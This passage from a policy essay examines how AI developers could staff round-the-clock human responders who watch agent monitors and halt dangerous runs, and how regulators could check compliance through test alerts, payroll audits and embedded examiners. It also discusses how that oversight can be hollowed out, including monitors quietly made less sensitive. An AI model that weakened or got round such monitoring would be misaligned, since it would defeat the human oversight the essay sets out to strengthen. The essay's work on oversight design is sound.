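| Time-limited waivers | Let small developers continue | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Shared response teams | Reduce the number of specialists needed | Several developers have an incident on the same night |
| Retraining engineers | Supplies responders within months | They mistake a model's behaviour for ordinary hacking |
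| Funded training places | Adds specialists after some years | Graduates find nobody to supervise them |

The first remedy suits AI best because most of the work can wait. A hospital short of nurses closes beds, and a developer short of responders could run its dangerous work only when someone is on duty. Covering a post for 40 hours a week takes 1.3 FTE, compared with 5.5 for round-the-clock cover. Hacking tests with the safeguards switched off could run from nine to five, and the computers could do safer work overnight. Only a developer that wanted to run such tests through the night would need round-the-clock cover.

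Limiting tests to hours when trained staff are on duty would have mattered in July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. It would not have prevented everything, because agents can also do harm during staffed hours. A long training run is harder to interrupt every evening than a test, because the company would have to save and reload the model each day and the run would take about four times as long. The company would instead have to delay the start of those runs until the full crew was ready.

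Anthropic's announcement suggests that an AI developer can tolerate a short wait. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for changes in staffing and technology, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". He also called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels if safety had not kept pace, Ortutay reports. But a company that had just raised $81 billion could afford a six-week delay more easily than most, and it was free to reverse its decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its own research, which would be long enough to teach responders how that model differs from the last.

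A phase-in is useful only if it is much shorter than the nursing-home rule's. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, so a five-year schedule written for the company as it was in 2024 would have been out of date long before it ended. A developer could reasonably have an on-call responder with stop authority within three months, since the largest developers already have such people. It might then have a year to staff a post and another six months for every responder to pass the examination.

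Waivers are for developers that have tried to hire and failed. The nursing-home rule contains most of the conditions a good waiver needs: evidence of a real search at a competitive wage, a bar on waiver applicants with bad records, and someone available by telephone during the uncovered hours. An AI waiver should also limit the work, so that a developer without trained safety staff at night could not run its most dangerous tests then. Otherwise the developer could take the same risks with fewer people watching. The waiver should lapse after six months unless the regulator renews it, so that the developer has to apply again. California did something similar in the winter of 2020–21, when it let hospitals exceed its nurse-to-patient ratios during a surge of Covid-19 and withdrew the general permission once the surge had passed.

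Shared teams have a precedent in mining. After 12 American miners died in the Sago disaster of 2006, Congress required every underground coal mine to have rescue teams within an hour's travel. A mine can employ its own teams, contract for them, or join with other mines, and small mines can rely on teams that the state provides, but the rescuers have to train regularly at the mines they cover.

For AI developers, sharing staff would reduce the number needed most among specialists. Ten developers that each keep one specialist on duty around the clock need 55 FTE, while a shared service with two always on duty needs 11. If each developer needs a specialist on one night in 20, independently of the others, three or more would need one on the same night about four times a year, so two specialists would usually be enough.

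Sharing a response team assumes that emergencies at different developers are independent, and this is its weak point. Developers use many of the same tests and software packages, so a flaw that one company's agents discover may also be available to another company's agents that week. A shared team would also see several rivals' secrets, and would know each company's models less well than that company's own staff. It should therefore only advise, and the developer's own responder should keep the power to stop a run.

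Retraining is the main way to fill the responder posts. The danger is that retrained responders will repeat the misjudgment of June 27, so the examination has to test whether several weeks of training with transcripts are enough to prevent that.

Funding more training places would help least in the short run. The fellowships already have far more applicants than they can take and more graduates than employers can absorb, and paying for another thousand beginners would not produce the senior specialists who are missing. Public money would be better spent on paying experienced researchers to supervise, or on supporting mid-career engineers who cannot afford six months without pay. Funded training can also fail when hiring stops. The American government's CyberCorps scholarships pay for a cybersecurity degree in return for a period of government work, but in 2025 some graduates could not find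 the jobs they had promised to take because agencies had stopped hiring.

### Whether a mandate creates its own supply

Supporters of mandates often respond to the shortage argument by saying that people will train for jobs the law guarantees. California's mandatory nurse ratios offer some support for this. Mark and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2006 nurses' real wages grew by as much as 12 per cent more in the state's cities than in cities elsewhere. The number of new graduates from California's nursing schools roughly doubled over the decade. But the state also spent heavily on extra training places, including a $90 million programme that began in 2005, and nursing schools expanded in other states that had no ratios. The mandate probably helped to increase the supply of nurses, but it did not do so alone or quickly.

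Employers may also meet a requirement with lower-paid staff. When California and Ohio set minimum hours for nursing homes, long before the federal rule, total staffing rose, but Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015) found that homes shifted the mix from nurses towards aides and cut other staff. The federal rule's separate minimum for registered nurses was meant to prevent this. A law on AI that counted "safety staff" without requiring them to pass an examination would encourage the same substitution.

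Europe's data protection officers are a more extreme case. In 2016 the IAPP estimated that the GDPR would create a need for 75,000 of them worldwide. By 2019 it estimated that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. The profession could not grow that fast, so many companies gave the title to a lawyer or an IT manager they already employed, and others shared an outside consultant. As a result, the posts were often filled in name only.

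The prospects for recruiting enough duty responders are fairly good, because the pool of engineers is large, retraining takes months, and the pay would be attractive. The supply of senior specialists will grow much more slowly, because becoming one takes years of research and the people who could teach the next group are also needed on the rota. The law should therefore require as few senior specialists as is safe, through on-call duty and shared teams.

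A mandate could also tie its timetable to the supply of qualified people. For instance, the requirement for a staffed post might begin once 250 people have passed the responder's examination, which would cover the 110 FTE in the example and leave room for resignations and for people who prefer their old jobs. Developers could delay such a requirement by training nobody, but a fixed final date of, say, 18 months would remove the incentive to do so. After that date, a developer with too few qualified people would have to limit its dangerous work to the hours it could cover.

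## Checking compliance with a regulator that is short of staff

A regulator can check compliance with most of a staffing rule through company records and surprise tests, which require few people and little knowledge of AI. Judging whether a responder was right to let a run continue requires an expert, and regulators struggle to hire experts. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Claims about who was on duty are among the easier ones to check, because people leave records when they work.

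### The inspection

An inspector could make five checks:

1. Pick three past weeks, including a public holiday, and ask who was on duty in every hour of them.
2. Compare those names with records of pay, leave, building access and computer logins.
3. Read each person's training file, and confirm that they passed the examination before their first shift and have since taken the short test for each new model.
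4. Send test alerts without warning, mostly at night and at weekends.
5. Read a sample of past decisions to stop work or let it continue.

Pay records showed that many American nursing homes had overstated their staffing. CMS, the agency behind the nursing-home rule, used to rely on figures that the homes reported themselves, and began collecting payroll data in 2016. Two years later Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had fewer staff on the new figures than on the old ones, and that homes had on average 11 per cent fewer nurses at weekends. In 2019 Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found in the payroll data that staffing rose around the time of a home's yearly inspection and fell afterwards. An AI developer could also raise staffing before an announced visit, so the inspector should choose past weeks to check. Office entry records don't cover staff who are on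 call at home, so for them the inspector needs paging records and on-call payments.

A test alert works only if the responder cannot tell it from a real one. The inspector supplies a recording of an agent doing something forbidden. One person at the developer who is not on the rota feeds it into the monitor, attached to a cheap training job that the company can do without. The inspector then notes when someone opened the alert, when they decided what to do and when the job stopped. OpenAI's response on September 20 would have scored well on the time taken to open the alert but badly on the time taken to stop the job.

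Suppose the inspector sends 20 test alerts a year and staff answer every one in time. A developer that misses 14 per cent of its alerts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent, or one alert in seven. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the inspector would need 59 successes in a row. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299, which would mean waking somebody almost every night of the year.

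The inspector can make better use of 20 tests by scheduling them for times when the post is most likely to be empty. If a developer leaves its post empty for eight hours every Sunday night, or one hour in every 21, then 20 tests at random hours would miss the gap 38 per cent of the time, but a single test in the middle of a Sunday night would find it.

There are also far more records of real alerts than of tests. If the inspector draws 299 urgent alerts at random from the past year and finds that staff decided each one within the limit, the failure rate for real alerts is probably below 1 per cent. The inspector should draw the sample from the monitor's log rather than the paging system's, which may omit alerts that never reached anyone.

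Reading past decisions is slower and needs specialists. The inspector might take 40 decisions a year from each developer, half at random and half from the most serious alerts, and give each decision to two specialists who don't know how the case ended. People who know that a run caused harm tend to think the danger was obvious all along, and so to judge the responder unfairly.

The inspector should also ask for the developer's list of near-misses, because a company that runs thousands of agents and has recorded none is probably not looking for them. On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies recommend drills, severity scores and independent external auditors, and they define a near-miss as an event that did not become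 an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

None of this takes many people. The figures below are invented but should be roughly right for ten developers, assuming each employee works 1,600 hours a year.

| Task | Work in a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records and training files | Four visits to each developer by two inspectors for two weeks | 4 FTE |
| Test alerts | 200 alerts, at a day's work each | 1 FTE |
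| Past decisions | 400 decisions, each taking two specialists half a day | 2 FTE |

Only the two specialists would have to understand frontier models well. An accountant or a labour inspector could do most of the rest.

### Signs of hollow compliance

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The operators were at their posts, so a check of the rota or the door records would have found nothing wrong. An AI developer could likewise list someone on duty for every hour and still have nobody who would stop a dangerous run.

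| Sign | Where an inspector would find it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the rota without real duties | No logins, alerts or on-call pay during the person's shifts | A quiet month |
| One person in several posts | The same name on two rotas, or a full day of ordinary work after a night shift | A swap that nobody recorded |
| Staff who never stop anything | Hundreds of urgent alerts without a halt | Well-behaved models, or a monitor that raises too many alarms |
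| Alerts tuned down to fit the rota | Fewer alerts per session after a change of settings | A better monitor |
| Stock reasons for continuing | The same sentence in dozens of log entries | Many alerts with one harmless cause |

Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so an inspector should treat it as a reason to look further. Simple arithmetic can help the inspector decide where to look. If one urgent alert in 50 is real, the chance of 200 in a row with no real one is less than 2 per cent, so a responder who has handled 200 without a halt has probably let something through. If only one in 1,000 is real, the same record is normal. The inspector therefore needs an estimate of how common real alerts are, which can come from the review of past decisions.

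Tuning down the monitor is harder to catch because the developer can call it an improvement, and sometimes it will be one. The inspector could keep 50 recorded incidents, run them through the current monitor every quarter and count how many would still page someone. If 45 did in January and only 30 do in April, the monitor has become less sensitive, regardless of any change in the number of false alarms. The inspector would have to replace some of the recordings each time, or the developer could adjust its monitor to recognise only those 50.

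Someone reported the problem at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and night staff at an AI developer will know before any inspector does if a colleague is listed on the rota but not doing the job. A confidential telephone line to the regulator would let them report it and would cost very little.

### What the regulators have

Seven people is a small team, but the bodies that might have to supply it are short of money, staff or authority.

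| Body | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in autumn 2025, with 35 more planned | €46.5 million | Can fine them |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical | Roughly $80 million a year | None |
| US centre for testing AI models (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None |
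| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | The Attorney General can sue |

The EU's office has the most power of the four, but it also has a lot of other work. Transformer counted more than 100 responsibilities, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. Recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Commission also tries to balance 27 nationalities. The office had still hired some good people, including a researcher from Google and another from the UK institute, but at least two of its staff had left for that institute within the year.

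The American centre has had more trouble with politics than with recruitment. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Its staff are widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington. But developers don't have to do what they say, and a regulator whose director can be removed after four days may hesitate to find fault with a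 company the White House likes.

California's staffing is harder to assess because neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General seems to have said how many people work on SB 53. The emergency office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's guide to the law. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

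The UK's remedy has worked best of those that governments have tried. AISI paid more than usual civil service rates, opened many technical posts to nearly all nationalities and avoided much of the normal bureaucracy. OpenAI and Anthropic list weaknesses found by its testers in the documentation of their recent models, but credit none to the American centre. However, AISI tests models and does not enforce a law, so its experience does not show whether companies would be as open with an inspector.

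The United States tried surge hiring under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which had brought more than 200 AI specialists into government by the summer of 2024. Many were still on probation in early 2025, when the next administration began dismissing probationary staff across the government. Fellowships, such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, place specialists in government for a year or two. They are quick to arrange and suit people who don't want a career in the civil service. However, a fellow leaves at about the time he has learned how one developer's systems work. A private donor also often pays the salary, so a developer could question the fellow's independence as an inspector.

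A bill from the House Science Committee would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million, and an earlier draft law would have authorised $100 million, Transformer reports. At $300,000 each, the seven inspectors would cost $2.1 million a year, about a fifth of the centre's present $10 million. Developers could also fund the regulator through fees, as nuclear plants do for most of the NRC's budget. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to finance an AI regulator in this way. Fees would protect the regulator from budget cuts, but a hostile president could still weaken it.

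### Outside auditors

A regulator that cannot hire enough inspectors can make developers pay auditors to do the checking, as Illinois will from 2028. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, presumably because hardly any firm could do the work yet, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and anyone could report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator find auditors and remove bad ones, but it would not increase the supply of qualified auditors.

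The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set audit requirements by company size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, thresholds that roughly five companies reach, would also have to retain a licensed organisation to assess it on a continuing basis. A yearly audit could compare the rota with the payroll, but only continuing assessment would be likely to reveal within weeks that a company had made its alerts less sensitive.

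The bill may no longer override Illinois's audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws.

The strongest evidence on how to use auditors comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The arrangement would transfer easily to payroll checks and test alerts,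 although a responder's judgment is harder to measure than smoke.

American proposals contain only part of it. The draft law that preceded the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an auditor's licence for material failures of independence, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The auditor would report to the federal centre, but the developer would hire the auditor and could presumably choose a lenient one. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses that an audited model causes. That should attract more firms to the work, but it would also give them one less reason to be careful.

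The main difficulty remains the supply of outside verifiers. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once the market for them was robust enough to resist undue influence by the companies they check.

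A legislature can require audits of night cover without waiting for that market, because large accounting firms already know how to compare rotas with payrolls and could start in the law's first year. The regulator would run the test alerts and review past decisions itself until enough auditors could judge a transcript. An auditor hired under the White House accord is a weaker substitute. The accord is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and a signatory could leave the night shift out of the auditor's instructions.

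### Embedded examiners

An embedded examiner is an outside inspector who works inside a company and sees its safety work as it happens. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit independent evaluators of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, describes them as having employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It would begin with three areas, including how a developer monitors its own agents, and a night rota would fit under that heading.

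Someone with that access could spot much of what a visiting inspector would miss, such as that the person on the Sunday rota had moved to another team, or that responders had stopped halting runs after a manager complained. OpenAI's first assessors do not seem to have such access, since none could read the company's internal messages when the programme began. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

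Until a law requires the arrangement, a company can end it when it becomes inconvenient. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading companies have dropped or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has a reason to state this strongly, but Stelling and colleagues also found cases where companies weakened their frameworks without explanation.

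*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would use federal employees instead. Teams of examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. The proposal takes its examples from banks, nuclear plants and the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in weapons factories. The examiners would cover national security but not business decisions. A developer would probably argue that its night rota is a business decision, so a staffing law that used these examiners would have to include the rota in their remit.

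In September, Senate negotiators were considering a less ambitious measure that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). An auditor who came only to test a model would have little reason to ask who was on duty at night.

Nuclear plants and banks have had examiners on site for decades, with mixed results. The NRC already had resident inspectors at nuclear plants when the Peach Bottom operators were sleeping on duty. Inspectors who mostly work office hours can easily miss what happens at night. Federal Reserve supervisors saw many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023 but did not force the bank to fix them soon enough, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners can also come to share the views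 of the companies they inspect, so the NRC moves its resident inspectors to another plant after a few years.

An AI examiner should therefore visit on some nights and weekends, move to a different developer about every two years, and be able to trigger a penalty without a committee's approval. The developer must not count her as part of its required round-the-clock staff, because if responders began asking her whether to halt a run, she would soon be inspecting her own decisions.

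Embedding two examiners during office hours at each of the five largest developers would take 13 full-time-equivalent staff, almost twice as many as periodic inspection of all ten developers. A regulator with only seven people should probably start with visits and test alerts, then embed its next recruits at the developers with the worst results.

### Penalties for an empty post

The right penalty depends on why nobody was on duty. It should differ for a developer that advertised for six months at a good salary and found no one, one that left the post empty to save money, and one that falsified its rota.

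| Reason for the gap | Suitable penalty |
|---|---|
| A real search that failed | No risky work during uncovered hours |
| Neglect or saving money | The same limit, a fine for each uncovered day, and public notice |
| A false rota or false records | A much larger fine, public notice, and personal liability for the executive who signed |

Fines do little when trained staff are scarce, because a fined company either still cannot find anyone or hires someone away from a competitor. They work better against neglect, if they are large enough. At $500,000 per employee, staffing a post costs $2.9 million a year, so leaving it empty saves about $8,000 a day. If inspectors catch one in 20 unstaffed days, the fine for that day must exceed $160,000 to outweigh the savings. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough if each day counted as a separate violation. If a whole year's gap counted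 as one violation, the company would still save $1.9 million after paying the fine.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress on emergency shutdown, would allow much higher penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Even the larger penalty would equal only a few hours' revenue for Anthropic, which earned more than $100 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, but a start-up might not survive a week of it.

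A limit on what may run while the post is empty works for rich and poor companies alike. It also keeps the public safe during that time, and it ends as soon as someone qualified is on duty. Peach Bottom's owner paid a fine of $1.25 million in 1988, but the plant was kept closed for about two years, and replacing its electricity cost far more than the fine. The limit is also easy to enforce. A developer's computers record when each job starts and stops, so the regulator's software can match those times against the rota and list every risky job that ran without cover.

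A legislature would have to create this power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026) reports that disobeying a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would carry civil or criminal penalties. But one unstaffed night shift would rarely count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so a staffing law needs a smaller power with a lower threshold.

Publishing a gap in a developer's staffing requires almost nothing of the regulator, and it gives customers and investors something to ask about. The regulator should wait until the developer has closed the gap, because a notice that nobody is on duty on Sunday nights would help anyone planning to attack the developer.

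The personal liability in the table's last row could rest on a signed statement. Under Jayapal's proposal, executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. For night cover, the accountable executive could sign a list of every hour in the quarter when no trained safety staff were on duty. This suits a small regulator because an inspector would need to find only one uncovered hour missing from the list to have a case. But perjury requires a knowing lie, and an executive who avoided learning about gaps in cover might escape liability, so the law should also require her to state how she checked for them.

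A regulator that is short of staff will also miss deadlines, so a statute has to specify what happens when it does. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, extendable by another 30, and would allow the company to release the model if the review was not finished by then. In a staffing law, the same default would reward developers for submitting staffing plans too long to review in time. A better default would hold the developer to the fixed minimum of one responder and a time limit for decisions until the regulator had approved its plan.

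### The shared pool of experts

Developers, auditors and regulators would all hire from the same small field, and opponents can fairly object that every person hired as an inspector leaves one fewer to work as a responder. People do move between these employers. Of the 18 people whom the Carnegie guide credits as writers or advisers, one has since joined California's emergency office, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Senior staff at the UK's institute came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

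Enforcement would need fewer staff than the objection suggests, and most of the demand for specialists would come from the mandate itself. Ten developers would need 55 senior specialists, or 11 if they shared a service, while inspecting them would take two. Adding the 13 embedded examiners brings the regulator's total to 15, about 2 per cent of the roughly 620 technical safety staff counted in 2025, and some of the examiners could be security engineers.

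Regulators could further reduce their share of the work by pooling results. A test alert that OpenAI's staff answered at 3 a.m. is equally good evidence in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, so the regulators could take turns sending test alerts. They would need an agreement on handling confidential information, and a regulator that relied on another's inspections would need to be able to repeat some of them.

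The harder part of the objection is that inspectors may not be independent. An inspector who used to work at Anthropic may go easy on former colleagues, or on a company that might hire her next. A long ban on moving between the regulator and developers would deter many of the people regulators most want, because they would be giving up later jobs at several times the salary. Narrower rules would deter fewer of them. The regulator could keep each inspector off cases involving a former employer for two years, and bar her from taking a job with any company she had inspected in the past year. If only two specialists review the decisions of ten developers, even these rules could disqualify both from a case. The regulator could then borrow a reviewer from AISI or a university.

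People who took the same courses and read the same papers may also make the same mistakes. If a responder, an auditor and an inspector all believe that one kind of message between agents is harmless, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Recorded incidents provide a partial test of such beliefs, because the logs show what the agents did next. A regulator could give its own specialists some of these cases every year, with the endings removed, and publish how many they got wrong.
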